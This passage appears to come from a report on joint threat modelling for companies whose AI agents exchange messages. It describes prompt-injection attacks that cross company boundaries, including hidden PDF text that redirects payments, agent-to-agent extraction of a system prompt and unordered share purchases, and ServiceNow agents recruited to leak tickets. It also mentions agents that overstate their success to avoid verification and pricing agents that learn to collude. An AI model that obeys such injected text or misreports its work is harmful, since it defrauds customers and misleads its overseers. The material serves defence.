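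The objection is mostly right, and it is strongest for Vercel, which had no contract with Context.ai and probably didn't know the connection existed. Nobody would have been invited to a threat modelling session. Companies can jointly model only the relationships they know about, so they have to block unapproved apps first.

Joint workshops are also impractical when a supplier has many customers. Salesloft could not have held 700 of them. A customer might learn part of what a workshop would reveal by asking, in an ordinary supplier questionnaire, how many companies' tokens the supplier keeps in one place. In a workshop, Asana would probably have said in good faith that its server kept customers' data separate. A test would have been more useful. Asana could have set up two dummy customers, had one repeatedly try to read the other's data, and shown real customers the result, though even that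 might have missed a bug that appears only under unusual conditions.

The remaining work doesn't require a full workshop with each customer, but I don't think questionnaires are enough. The supplier has to learn what the tokens it holds can access, and customers need to know what happens to those tokens when something goes wrong.

The supplier, a few of its larger customers and the platform that accepts the tokens could cover this in one session a year. The platform would attend because Salesforce and Google could revoke tokens that the supplier had lost track of. The group would need to work out which tokens would still work if the supplier suddenly shut down its servers, who would revoke them, and who would tell their owners.

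## Malicious instructions passed between organisations' agents

Prompt injection is easier than stealing a supplier's tokens, which requires breaking into the supplier first, because the attacker only has to get text in front of an agent. In the parcel theft, one sentence in a returns form was enough to cause damage at a company the thief had never contacted. Researchers have staged attacks like this in laboratories since 2024, but there is much less evidence from live systems.

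### How an instruction crosses a boundary

Suppose an insurer's agent reads repair estimates and sends a summary of each approved claim to a payment company. The payment company's agent pays the garage and can also update the bank details it holds. An attacker emails the insurer a PDF estimate containing a request, in tiny white type, for whoever handles the claim to use a new account number.

The insurer's agent reads the whole file, including the sentence that a person would miss. It can't change anyone's bank details, so no harm happens at this stage. But its job is to summarise, and a summary of a bill may naturally mention where to send the money. The payment company's agent receives this summary over a secure channel from a long-standing client and treats the account number as the client's instruction. It then changes the bank details using its own permissions, which neither the attacker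 nor the insurer's agent had.

The attacker doesn't need access to the channel between the companies. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that in such attacks the compromised agent passes the text on through its normal interface. Encrypting the channel would protect the malicious text from tampering in transit but wouldn't stop the agent from sending it.

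Each company sees something slightly unusual at most. The insurer's log has a summary that includes an account number, which most summaries don't. The payment company's log shows a client updating a garage's bank details, as clients sometimes do. The garage notices that a payment is late. Anyone who saw all three facts together would suspect fraud, but each is in a different company's records.

Liu, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Canary-Mas*, measured how much the missing context matters by staging attacks among cooperating agents and trying to identify the agent responsible. They used either the protocol's logs or evidence that linked what each agent received to what it did next. On a scale from 0 to 100%, where both missed culprits and false accusations lowered the score, identification scored 29.7% with the protocol logs and 95.5% with the linked evidence. The researchers held all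 the records, whereas real partners would have to agree to share theirs.

### Early experiments: self-copying text and trusted peers

In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) built chains of agents in which the first read an email, a PDF or a web page and the others refined its output in roles such as summariser and editor. They compared two versions of malicious text planted in the document the first agent read. One asked that agent to pass on an order, while the other also told each agent to copy the full text to the next.

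When each agent saw only part of the message history, the simple order often failed to get past the second agent. The self-copying text could travel further, but it succeeded about 20% less often than when all the agents shared their full history. This restricted setup is the better model of a link between companies, since a partner rarely sees the other side's whole conversation.

Some of these attacks needed several agents. To steal data, the malicious text had to pass through three: the first read the document, the second opened a database and attached the records, and the third, which could write code, sent them out. A review of any one agent's permissions might have found nothing alarming.

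Lee and Tiwari used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, both long out of date. Attacks succeeded less often against GPT-3.5, partly because it often garbled the instructions or did nothing, so the success rates are a poor guide to current agents.

The other experiment is relevant to partners who share a memory store. In a simulated town of 50 agents that talked in random pairs, malicious text spread from one agent to all the others in about 11 turns. It spread that far only because it also caused the model that rated memories for importance to give it the highest score. Without the inflated score, the text died out after about three turns.

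*The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) tested trust between agents by checking whether a model with command-line access would run a malicious command because another agent requested it. Every model did, and the request needed no special wording to override the model's instructions. Newer models may refuse more often.

In October 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that an agent can also attack the agent that consults it. The team built a financial assistant that could see a customer's portfolio and buy shares. It used A2A to get market news from a malicious research assistant.

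In one demonstration, the research assistant asked clarifying questions before it delivered the news. The financial assistant's answers revealed its own instructions, its list of tools and the customer's earlier conversation. In a second demonstration, extra requests led the financial assistant to buy ten shares that the customer had not ordered. The news summary arrived as expected both times, and an ordinary customer would probably have seen nothing else on the screen.

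The A2A protocol lets agents exchange several messages about one task and remember the earlier ones, which gives a malicious agent time to adapt its approach. Unit 42 found no flaw in the protocol and had not seen criminals use the technique. Its two demonstrations are too few to show how often the technique would work.

### A test on a real product

AppOmni, which sells security for business software, tested ServiceNow's Now Assist, a commercial product whose agents can find and recruit one another. Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's chief of security research, created a user account that could file support tickets but not read other people's. He then used that account to file a ticket with malicious text in the description.

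An administrator then asked an agent to categorise the ticket. The agent read the description and recruited a more powerful agent, which copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the attacker's ticket. This worked because the agents ran with the administrator's privileges. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to send data out by email. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

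By default, ServiceNow's product put agents deployed to the same channel on one team and let them discover each other. ServiceNow told AppOmni that the agents were behaving as intended, and it clarified its documentation. The Hacker News reported AppOmni's finding in November 2025.

AppOmni sells a tool to detect such attacks, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but its account is specific enough for a customer to check. The test took place inside one organisation. The same attack could easily happen between partners, since companies often let suppliers and customers file tickets, and an attacker could put the malicious instructions in one.

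### Mixed results in 2026

Some newer experiments are more reassuring. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues put six coding agents on a shared project and gave one of them an ideology to spread by direct message. An ideology of AI supremacy spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, but not among those running GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. Harmless causes such as whale welfare spread more widely. When the infected agent could reach the rest only through one intermediary, the ideas usually stopped there, and a short warning in the agents' instructions almost eliminated the spread. The researchers call the risk real but currently limited. Several of them work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

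*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes another test, in which an attack on coding agents carried by social media posts never reached a second hop. In small trials with A2A, *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) found that a single malicious prompt failed in all five trials, but repeating it up to 15 times in a conversation succeeded in three of five. Organisations may therefore need to limit how many times a partner's agent can repeat a request.

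Liu and colleagues' results are much less reassuring. They ran 975 pairs of business tasks in areas such as finance and healthcare. The two tasks in each pair were identical except that in one, a legitimate participant made a single malicious change. For example, an agent might claim an approval it had no authority to give, or reuse an old result in the wrong task. The immediate deception often had a success rate of at least 90%. Between 7.1% and 100% of the successful deceptions then caused harm in the task, depending on the model and the kind of attack.

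The type of message may explain much of the difference. A model can detect that a sudden demand for AI supremacy is strange, but a false approval looks like ordinary work. An attacker targeting two business partners would presumably choose the ordinary-looking message. The wide range in the harm figures also suggests that harm depends heavily on whether a later agent checks a claim before acting on it.

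### Attempts on a live network

Researchers staged all of this, and none of it connected two real companies' agents. The best-known evidence of attempts outside research comes from Moltbook, a Reddit-style site for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Simula's *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026) counted 506 prompt injection attempts among 19,802 posts in the first 72 hours, or about one post in 39.

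The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* cites this count as a sign that the risk "isn't hypothetical". That is fair about attempts, but the count doesn't show how many agents obeyed the instructions. In their report, Riegler and Gautam traced 60 of the posts to one account, which published nearly the same text each time.

*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) examined how agents responded to attack posts over nine days. Software flagged 15,915 attacks, of which 3.7% were prompt injections. About 4.9% of responses to attack posts were compliant, and 7.5% were defensive, such as warnings. The 4.9% is a loose measure of how often attacks succeeded, because an agent that wrote a compliant reply may have done nothing beyond replying.

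10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026) found 3,378 explicitly malicious posts among 228,684 over 17 days, or about 1.5%. It also notes that people can post through agents' accounts. In Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, Riegler says that somebody had instructed the most prolific manipulators to behave as they did. It makes no difference to an agent reading a post whether a person or another agent wrote it.

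Moltbook shows that people will quickly try prompt injection once they have an audience of agents. However, the site is a poor model of a business partnership. Partners have contracts and deal with far fewer strangers, but their agents have more reason to trust one another and more valuable permissions to misuse.

### What four protocols leave to the partners

A protocol can help with some of this. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) compares MCP and A2A with two less familiar protocols, Agora and the Agent Network Protocol (ANP). Agora lets agents negotiate their own message formats in shared documents, and ANP gives agents cryptographic identities that don't depend on a central authority. The last column below shows what the partners still have to settle.

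| Protocol | Identity | Authority | Integrity | Left to the partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Servers can register without strict checks, and nothing ties a tool's name to its provider. | Permissions are coarse, and tokens rarely expire. | Signatures on tools and updates are not mandatory. | Approve each server and tie each tool to one provider. |
| A2A | Standard login tokens authenticate agents, but agents choose their own names. | Tokens are often broad, with no strict limit on their lifetime. | Claims in cards and tasks need no proof of who issued them. | Narrow the tokens, verify the cards and decide what a message may trigger. |
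| Agora | Agents declare their own identities, and proof is optional. | Temporary privileges can outlast the negotiation that created them. | Negotiated documents can change without detection. | Add identity checks, signatures and expiry dates. |
| ANP | Cryptographic identifiers give strong proof of identity. | Roles limit access, but agents may reuse tokens across layers. | Core items carry signatures, but checks on other components are incomplete. | Check those components and coordinate policies and updates. |

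Anbiaee and colleagues based their ratings on the protocols' designs and their own judgement, without incident data. Some details may be out of date, since A2A now supports optional signatures on agent cards.

One test of a weakness in MCP gave a client access to two servers offering a payment tool with the same name, one of them run by an attacker. When the client chose the first server in its list, it used the attacker's tool in all 100 trials with the attacker listed first and in none with the legitimate server first. When the tools' descriptions were also identical and the client chose at random, it picked the attacker's tool 52 times out of 100. Partners can avoid this by specifying the provider as well as the tool.

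Better identity checks would not stop the insurance fraud. If the insurer signed every summary, the signature would prove that the summary came from the insurer's agent and that nobody changed it on the way. But the attacker's account number would already be in the summary when the agent signed it, so the payment company would receive a fraudulent instruction with a valid signature.

Liu and colleagues distinguish between whether a message is valid and whether it is allowed to cause an action. A message is valid if it meets the protocol's requirements for identity and format. It is allowed to cause an action if the sender's role and the task give it authority over that action. An authorised action needs both. A2A can help establish that a claim summary is valid, but only the insurer and the payment company can decide whether such a summary may ever change bank details.

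The client has a similar problem with the reply, since A2A hides the other agent's internal workings. A signature would identify who produced the result but wouldn't show how they produced it. *A2ABreak* (2026) notes that it also wouldn't show which credentials the agent collected in the process.

### Defences one company can apply alone

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested several defences on a system of six agents with 14 routes of attack. With four defences, the overall success rate of attacks fell from 31.2% to 4.2%. Their conference slides don't name the models or give the number of trials, so these figures are rough. Attackers who adapted their methods succeeded more than 85% of the time against a single defence.

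Filtering is the easiest defence to add. Software looks for suspicious instructions and removes them before an agent reads the text. Paul and Nandy found that cleaning text at every agent's boundary cut the success rate of indirect injection by 78%.

A result like this can be fragile. One defence that Lee and Tiwari tested inserted a special symbol to distinguish agents' text from the user's. It blocked every attack at first, but after they rewrote the malicious text to get around it, 76% of attacks succeeded.

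The insurer can filter the document better than the payment company can, because it has the original PDF and can look for hidden type. The payment company sees the account number only as part of a tidy summary. If the payment company relies on the insurer to filter the document, that belongs on the assumption list.

The company whose agent takes an action is usually responsible for having a person approve it. Unit 42 considers human approval the most effective defence, provided the request appears somewhere the model can't influence, such as a separate app. AppOmni says the attacks it demonstrated work only when tools run without supervision. Neither measured how often a reviewer would catch such an attack.

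A reviewer at the payment company would see a known client updating a garage's details, and might well approve the change. Only the insurer knows that the new account number came from an emailed PDF, so it would need to include that in the request. Even then, the reviewer should call the garage on a phone number already on file. Calling is too slow for every payment but reasonable for a change of bank account.

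The receiving company can also give its agent fewer permissions. In Paul and Nandy's system, limiting each agent to the tools its role required removed every way for an agent to gain extra powers. This limit doesn't stop an attacker from misusing the powers that remain, so the fraud still works if the payment agent's role includes changing bank details.

The payment company could improve on this with little effort by asking the insurer how it uses claim summaries. If the insurer never uses them to change bank details, the payment company can block such changes for messages of that type. Without asking, it might leave the permission in place for fear of breaking something a client needs.

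### Defences that need both companies

Tracking where text came from requires cooperation, because the sender has to label it and the receiver has to act on the label. Lee and Tiwari tried a simple version that put the sending agent's name in front of each message. Alone, this reduced the attack success rate by only 5%. Adding an instruction never to modify the user's request brought the rate down to 3%, and combining the name labels with the special symbol stopped every attack they tried. They wrote those attacks by hand and warn that automated methods may get past the labels.

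Paul and Nandy used a stronger version, in which the receiver verified a cryptographic record of each message's history before acting. It reduced successful injection between agents by 91%. Unlike a signature from the latest sender, such a record can show where the content originally came from, but only if that information is kept when an agent summarises the content. If the insurer's agent rewrites the estimate in its own words, and its software labels the whole summary as the insurer's, the receiver can no longer trace the account number to the PDF.

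Liu and colleagues tested a guard that checked whether a message had the authority for its proposed use and carried any restrictions forward to later agents. In finance tasks with one model, the guard lowered the average success rate of attacks from 86.1% to 53.8%. Their measure of harm further down the chain fell from 65.5% to 31.2%, but the agents also completed fewer tasks. This improvement would not justify letting the payment agent change bank details unsupervised, because on average more than half of the attacks still succeeded.

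Using separate agents for reading and acting looks more promising for this crossing. One agent, which has no powerful tools, reads the outside document and passes a few fixed fields to another that can act. AppOmni recommends a related measure, putting agents with different duties on separate teams, but gives no figures for its effect.

Between companies, this means replacing the free-text summary with an agreed form. The insurer would send a claim number, a garage's reference number and an amount, and the payment company would look up the bank account in its own records. The form would have no field for the attacker's sentence. The companies would lose some of the flexibility that made them want agents, and a person would have to handle any unusual claim. An attacker could still inflate the repair bill, which the payment company has no way to check.

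## Two published guides: the Australian framework and OWASP's threat list

The insurer and the payment company can agree on a form only after somebody has noticed that free text is dangerous. Two published guides could help partners notice such problems before they connect their agents. In their report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues group risks by who can control them. The *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025), from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free security guidance, applies a long list of threats to systems with several agents.

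### Three tiers of common rules

Reid and colleagues define a tier by the minimum set of rules that binds any two agents that interact. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent and can change any part of the system. Under federated governance, several organisations connect their agents under rules they all accept. In open environments, agents interact with unfamiliar agents and nobody has authority over both sides, so an organisation has to treat each unfamiliar agent as a possible attacker.

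The retailer and the courier belong in the federated tier because they have a contract. But a system can leave its tier without anyone deciding to move it. For example, if the insurer builds a claims portal for human customers and one of them uses an AI assistant to fill in a claim, the insurer's agent is now exchanging messages with an agent not covered by any agreement. Customers may not mention that they are using an assistant, so it is safer to mark every outside person on the data-flow diagram as a possible agent.

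The tiers don't fit suppliers well. When a vendor runs an agent for a customer, Reid and colleagues treat the two companies as jointly deploying one agent, which puts them under singular governance. That makes sense for counting agents, but Drift's customers had no control over the store where Salesloft kept their tokens, so they were far from having authority over the whole system. A company that relies on a supplier should also ask the questions for the federated tier.

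The federated rules consist of an agreement and shared infrastructure. The agreement is what the organisations promise one another, such as how they will configure their agents, who pays for damage and how they will settle disputes. The infrastructure is the technology they share, including message formats, identity systems and monitoring. For example, the insurer might promise in the agreement never to send bank details in a claim summary. If the message channel also rejects any summary that contains an account number, keeping that promise no longer depends on the insurer's agent behaving well.

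The partners may write these rules themselves, or an intermediary such as a marketplace may set them. Two traders on a marketplace can't rewrite its terms, so they would have to invite the operator to their session or treat its rules as fixed. There are still few live examples with agents on both sides. Reid and colleagues mention Pactum, whose agents negotiate with Walmart's suppliers within set limits, but people still negotiate for the suppliers.

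### Hidden systems, ambiguous words and stray connections

Reid and colleagues list nine conditions that matter once agents work across organisations. Some, such as many agents reacting to the same signal at once, concern whole markets. Four are more useful to a pair of partners planning a session.

The most basic problem is that neither company can see into the other's systems. Each has its own logs, identity system and monitoring, and these don't combine by default. Reid and colleagues propose a shared log that nobody can alter unnoticed, in which each company signs the record of what its own agents did, and a common identity system to link the entries. They don't ask partners to open everything to inspection. Linked records of this kind greatly improved identification of culprits in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. A company could still sign a false record, because a signature shows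 only that the company vouches for it, but it couldn't change the record later without being noticed.

Partners may also use the same word for different things. Reid and colleagues give "deadline" and "authorised" as examples, and a fixed form doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the insurer enters the full repair bill in the new form's claim amount field and expects the payment company to subtract the excess, the part that the customer pays. The payment company assumes that the insurer has already subtracted it. Every message has a valid signature and the right format, but the payment company overpays every garage. A dishonest garage that noticed could collect the excess from both the customer and the payment company.

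The form does help with missing information. In another of Reid and colleagues' examples, set inside one company, a contractor asks a chatbot to arrange a trip. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in a sentence that omits the departure airport. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. If the request had been a form, the empty fields would have made the agent stop and ask for the missing details.

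If two partners define a field differently, each can fill it in correctly by its own definition, and the form won't show the mismatch. To catch this, they need a written definition of each important term, and preferably a test. The insurer and the payment company could run ten old claims through both systems and compare the resulting amounts with what they paid.

An agent can also leave the channels the partners agreed to use. A partner's agent might send a link to a different server, or suggest continuing in another messaging system. Once the conversation moves, the agreed logs and filters no longer cover it. Reid and colleagues cite a demonstration by the security company Zenity Labs, which used prompt injection to make an agent set up a new chat connection. The agent then received messages from the attacker's bot over Telegram.

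The recommended defence is to let an agent connect only to approved services and to treat any address in a message as text, never as an instruction to connect. Reid and colleagues assign this entirely to the organisation that runs the agent, which is a little too simple because honest partners also change their addresses. If the courier moves to a new server without warning, the retailer's agent will refuse to connect, and a hurried engineer may remove the restriction. The partners should agree on how to announce a new address and who confirms it through another channel.

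### A spending limit that never reached the agent

The last of the four conditions is that one company can't undo an action by itself once the effects have reached another. Reid and colleagues illustrate this with a company that sends a procurement agent to an online marketplace to buy server hardware, with authority to spend up to $20,000. The suppliers also use agents, and maintenance problems stretch the negotiation over several days.

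Partway through, the person responsible realises the limit should have been $10,000. They correct it in the company's access management system, which records what each agent may do. But the agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The company's practical remedy is the marketplace's dispute process.

Nobody attacked anyone here, and the seller did nothing wrong. The buyer's engineers could have prevented the purchase on their own by making the agent check its limit again just before committing. The case still belongs in a joint session because the seller may have shipped the goods or turned away other customers by the time the buyer notices.

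Reid and colleagues also suggest safeguards in the shared infrastructure, such as having both agents send a structured acknowledgement of the terms before they commit. If the price were $16,000, both agents would acknowledge that price, so comparing their messages would reveal no problem. The acknowledgement helps only if a person reads it or software compares the price with the current limit.

Another safeguard is a cooling-off period before the transaction becomes final. This works if somebody at the buyer reviews purchases during that time, but the seller has to hold stock that it may not sell, and the parties would have to agree on who bears that cost. They can also test for the problem in advance by lowering the buying agent's limit during a practice negotiation and seeing whether it still accepts the higher price.

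### What the framework assigns to whom

Reid and colleagues identify who can act on each kind of failure. The table summarises their suggestions for the four conditions.

| Condition | Each company alone | In the agreement | In the shared infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners can't see into each other's systems | Test against imitations of the partner's agent | Require joint testing and incident reports | Provide common identities, a tamper-evident log and a test environment |
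| One company can't undo an action alone | Have a person approve large purchases, and filter outgoing data | Map the data flows and agree on an incident plan | Delay settlement and have both agents confirm the terms |
| Words mean different things | Replace free text with forms | Define the terms and settle how to resolve disputes | Enforce a common message format |
| Agents move to other channels | Allow only approved connections, and test whether an outsider can lure the agent away | None listed | None listed |

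The division between agreement and infrastructure isn't always sharp. Reid and colleagues list the shared vocabulary under the agreement in one place and under the infrastructure in another, with nearly the same description. In practice, it has to be in both, because a definition in a contract has no effect until an engineer builds it into the software.

Three of the tasks in the agreement column need all the partners. The first is to map the data that passes between them, so that each can check the flows against its own legal and contractual duties. Reid and colleagues limit this map to the flows the partners intend, but a threat model also has to cover unintended ones, such as an account number that travels from an emailed PDF into a payment instruction.

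Joint testing can find some of those. Reid and colleagues recommend deliberately compromising one agent in a test environment and watching what happens to the others, because tests of single agents can't reliably show how an attack spreads. If the partners have no shared environment, each can build imitations of the other's agent, but the results then depend on guesses about how the real one works. A wrong guess about the partner allowed the parcel theft.

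In the incident plan, the partners agree in advance how they will respond together to a data leak. Reid and colleagues also want partners to report incidents to one another, because a failure that starts in one company may become visible only in another, as happened with Context.ai and Vercel.

### Where the framework stops

Reid and colleagues offer a selection of controls and leave each organisation to choose, because a costly safeguard may not be worth it where the possible harm is small. This leaves open what partners should do if the payment company reasonably decides that a risk is too small to justify the expense, but most of the loss would fall on the insurer.

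The framework also leaves out failures in which people break rules they agreed to, and a joint session needs to cover these. Suppose the contract requires a person at the payment company to approve every change of bank details, but a manager with a backlog turns the approval step off for a week. Nothing in the contract, the data-flow map or last month's joint test would show that this had happened. The partners need to ask how each of them would find out if the other stopped doing what it had agreed to.

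Some harms may even profit every organisation taking part in the threat modelling. Reid and colleagues describe pricing agents that learn, without being instructed to, to keep prices high at customers' expense. Competing sellers would have little reason to list this as a threat, so somebody has to represent the people outside the agreement, as in the Irregular case.

### Seven layers and 47 threats

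OWASP's guide starts from the threats, building on the list in OWASP's earlier *Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations*. The guide's users analyse a system with MAESTRO, a method that Huang (2025) introduced in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Huang argued that older methods such as STRIDE don't explicitly consider how several agents affect one another.

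MAESTRO divides an agent system into seven layers. *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process*, part of an unofficial playbook derived from OWASP's guide, gives a checklist for each layer. The threats in the table come from these checklists or from Huang's lists. The examples are invented and involve two organisations.

| Layer | What it contains | A threat between organisations |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation model | The language model | The insurer's model invents a repair, and the payment company pays for it. |
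| 2. Data operations | Document stores, memory and the software that searches them | A supplier's agent writes false records to a memory store that its customer's agent also reads. |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The software that runs the agent and its tools | Two customers share a tool server, and one customer's agent changes data that the other's is using. |
| 4. Deployment infrastructure | Computers, storage and networks | The courier leaves a tool server open to the internet, and a stranger uses it to look up the retailer's orders. |
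| 5. Evaluation and observability | Logs, monitoring and human review | A supplier's dashboard shows one customer's confidential messages to another. |
| 6. Security and compliance | Logins, permissions and policy rules | The retailer withdraws an employee's authority, but the courier's agent still accepts that employee's requests. |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | People, outside services and other agents | An impostor registers an agent in the courier's name, and the retailer's agent sends it customers' addresses. |

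Huang describes security and compliance as a vertical layer that cuts across all the others. The playbook numbers its threats up to 47, and the first 15 come from OWASP's earlier list. *Case Studies*, another part of the playbook, summarises the guide's three worked examples, which are plausible scenarios rather than real incidents: an agent that handles expense claims, a group of agents that trade cryptocurrency, and a set of tools connected through MCP.

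Some of their threats are easy to overlook because they can occur without any component failing. The expense agent may approve a receipt on one submission and flag the same receipt on another, because a language model doesn't always give the same answer. An employee with a doubtful claim could keep submitting it until the agent approves it. For the same reason, a partner that tries an attack once and sees the agent refuse would be wrong to record the risk as dealt with.

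### A false rule that passes through three layers

According to the playbook, the most serious findings will probably come from threats that involve several layers. In the expense example, the model invents a rule, a search of the company's policy documents returns text that seems to support it, and the agent approves a claim on that basis.

Suppose an accounting firm runs this agent for a client, and the client owns the policy documents. In explaining one decision, the model wrongly writes that late-night taxis need no receipt (layer 1). The client stores the explanation in the same database as its policies. When the next taxi claim arrives, the search returns the sentence as though it were policy (layer 2). The agent then approves the claim, using its payment tool as designed (layer 3).

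Specialists who each examined one layer could miss this. The playbook's chapter on *cross layer scenarios* lists what each would see. Someone protecting the database would guard against outsiders but overlook false text from the agent's own model. Someone checking the tools would see correct calls. A reviewer who sampled the decisions would find that each cited a policy. In this version, the accounting firm controls layers 1 and 3 and the client controls layer 2, so neither could trace the whole path alone.

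The playbook suggests seven patterns of this kind. In one, poisoned data leads to an agent's action, which then affects other agents in the ecosystem. This fairly describes the insurance fraud, but the team still has to supply the details, such as the white text in the PDF and the payment agent's ability to change bank details.

Each partner company has its own set of MAESTRO layers, so a layer number alone doesn't identify the company. In the parcel theft, the retailer's framework copied the thief's sentence, the courier's model treated it as a request, and the courier's framework redirected the parcel. Labelling these steps "layer 3, layer 1, layer 3" hides the point where the attack crossed from one company to the other. Writing the owner's name beside each layer fixes this.

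### What the critics found missing

In *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) propose 17 further classes of threat. By their account, the guide omits ten and covers the other seven only in part. Most of their examples involve an agent that plans, one that carries out the plan and one that verifies the result. All three could belong to one company, but some of the threats are worse when the agents belong to different companies.

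One threat is an agent that overstates its success. In Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt's example, the agent does this to stop the verifying agent from reversing its work. A courier's agent might likewise report a failed delivery as complete, and the retailer would have no way to check until the customer complained. Another threat is a planning agent that forces through an action over the verifier's objections. A large company's agent could do this to a small supplier that can't realistically refuse the company's requests.

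Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt also point out that a defence can do harm. A filter that cleans up a message may change its meaning by removing a detail, so that a database returns the wrong records or sensitive ones. If the insurer filters what the payment company reads, the two should test ordinary messages as well as malicious ones. These threats come with only brief illustrations, so a team can't tell from them which threats are likely.

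In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) tried to measure how fully existing guidance covers the threats to these systems. They wrote an 86-chapter technical description of multi-agent systems and had generative AI search it for threats, which produced about 1,700 candidates. A professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI reviewed these. The researchers organised the risks into 193 main threats in nine categories, then scored 16 security frameworks against them on a three-point scale.

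OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative, the project behind the earlier threat list, scored highest, with 65.3% coverage. But Nguyen and colleagues also report that no framework achieved majority coverage of any category. The two results would be consistent if the scale runs from one to three and the percentage is the average score divided by three. OWASP's average would then be 1.96, just below the researchers' expected minimum of 2. The 65.3% figure would also make OWASP's coverage look better than it is, because a framework that ignored every threat would still score 33%.

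On average, the frameworks scored lowest on unpredictable model behaviour (1.231) and data leakage (1.340). Data leakage is a particular concern for partners, who can't take data back once it has reached the other organisation. But the study measures whether a framework covers a list of threats that an AI model largely generated. It doesn't show whether a team using OWASP's material would find more attacks than a team without it.

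### Following one attack through the system

Besides adding threats to a list, teams can trace how an attack moves through the system. Schneider recommends this in *Threat modeling agentic AI*, where he objects to threat models that record prompt injection as a single line, because attackers work in several steps. His method examines the system in five zones and builds scenarios of how an injected instruction could spread through planning, tool selection, memory and communication between agents.

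In the insurance fraud, tracing the sentence hidden in the PDF through planning and tool selection only retraces the known attack, but following it through memory reveals a new problem. If the insurer's agent has saved the false number as a fact about that garage, it may include that number in the next summary too. The payment company could discover the fraud and correct its own records, only for the insurer's agent to send the false number again. Tracing communication reveals another problem, since the insurer may send the same summaries to an outside accountant, who would also need to correct the number.

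This took four questions about one sentence and didn't require a catalogue of 47 threats. It works best when the team already has a plausible starting point, because a team that never thought of the PDF as a way in would not have begun. Schneider intends the method to supplement ordinary threat modelling, so it saves time only if the partners use it instead of the longer checklists during their joint session.

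### Who must act, and where the attack is

Reid and colleagues explain much more clearly who must do what. To counter an instruction that spreads between agents, they propose that each company filter text and limit its agent's permissions, that the agreement require joint attack tests, and that the infrastructure label text with its origin. The insurer and the payment company could turn these measures into a task list in an afternoon, but they wouldn't have learned from them that a claim summary could change a garage's bank details.

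OWASP's approach is better at finding the attack, and the playbook's most useful step for this may be its review of each crossing rather than its threat list. *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process* has the team check, for every crossing, whether the system verifies the caller's identity, whether the caller is allowed to take the requested action, and whether anything validates the input. The team also records where the system trusts data without verifying it. This step would have exposed the thief's route at the retailer and the courier, because the courier's agent trusted everything in the retailer's messages.

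The playbook is less helpful for assigning responsibility afterwards. It asks for a record of who is responsible for security decisions and an owner for each accepted risk. A manager can appoint these people within a company, but nobody has that power across several companies. The playbook's *Overview* says that blame for a harmful decision can spread across the model's provider, the framework's developer, the tool's author, the organisation that deployed the agent and the user. This is a good list of whom to invite, but the partners still need something like Reid and colleagues' division to settle who does what.

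A team following either guide could still have missed the open internet connection in the Irregular tests. The playbook has entries for network exposure and isolation, and Reid and colleagues recommend testing whether an agent can get out, but a team that already believed the machines were offline could have ticked off either item.

### Whether long lists waste the session

Critics could object that guides like OWASP's slow a session down without finding more threats. OWASP's playbook has seven checklists with 52 entries in total. At three minutes per entry, reading through them takes more than two and a half hours, before the team starts on the seven patterns that cross layers. Each threat that applies then needs ten pieces of information, including its severity, its likelihood and the affected components. The playbook also has a 30-minute version for a first pass.

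Teams spend some of that time discussing the same threat more than once. Huang lists denial of service separately at four layers. Nguyen and colleagues twice describe tools that run unseen when a user accepts an on-screen suggestion. Under the playbook, teams merge duplicates only at the end, after they have discussed them.

Long lists do seem to find threats that teams would otherwise miss. Nguyen and colleagues include an attack on systems that approve a request automatically if nobody answers in time. An attacker submits a risky request on a Friday, and a two-hour limit expires before anyone returns to work. Few teams would think of this unprompted, and it is a realistic danger for partners in different time zones, who may each assume the other is watching. Similarly, in the procurement example, a team thinking only about attackers could easily miss a limit that fails to reach an agent,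 but the playbook's sixth layer has an entry for how authority passes through a system.

The lists are worth using, but the partners don't have to read every entry aloud together. By a rough count, a dozen of the 52 entries plainly concern both sides, including shared memory, mismatched message formats and false identities. Going through those together would take around 36 minutes, and each company could go through the rest beforehand.

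That shortcut can leave out threats that the companies need to discuss together. The retailer's engineers dismissed prompt injection in the returns form because of what they assumed about the courier, so they would have left it out if they had sorted the list alone. Each company therefore also needs to bring every threat that it ruled out because of its assumptions about its partner.

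## What partners disclose and how they divide the work

A company that brings up the threats it has ruled out has to tell its partner where it believes it is safe, and why. Suppose the payment company holds changes of bank details for a person to review, but only when one client sends more than three in an hour. A thief who learned this could avoid review by sending three or fewer an hour. A competitor could estimate how many reviewers the company employs. A garage that lost money could use the session's notes in court to show that the company knew small frauds would get through. But the insurer relies on this check and can't judge its own risk without knowing something about it.

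### The case for publishing

Kohnfelder and Shostack want companies to publish their threat models, not just tell one partner about them, because anyone who builds on a product otherwise has to guess which threats its makers considered. If the courier had published a model stating that it expects clients to vet all text, the retailer's engineers could have read it before they connected the returns form. Customers can also use a published model to see which threats the supplier has left to them, and can drop defences that duplicate the supplier's.

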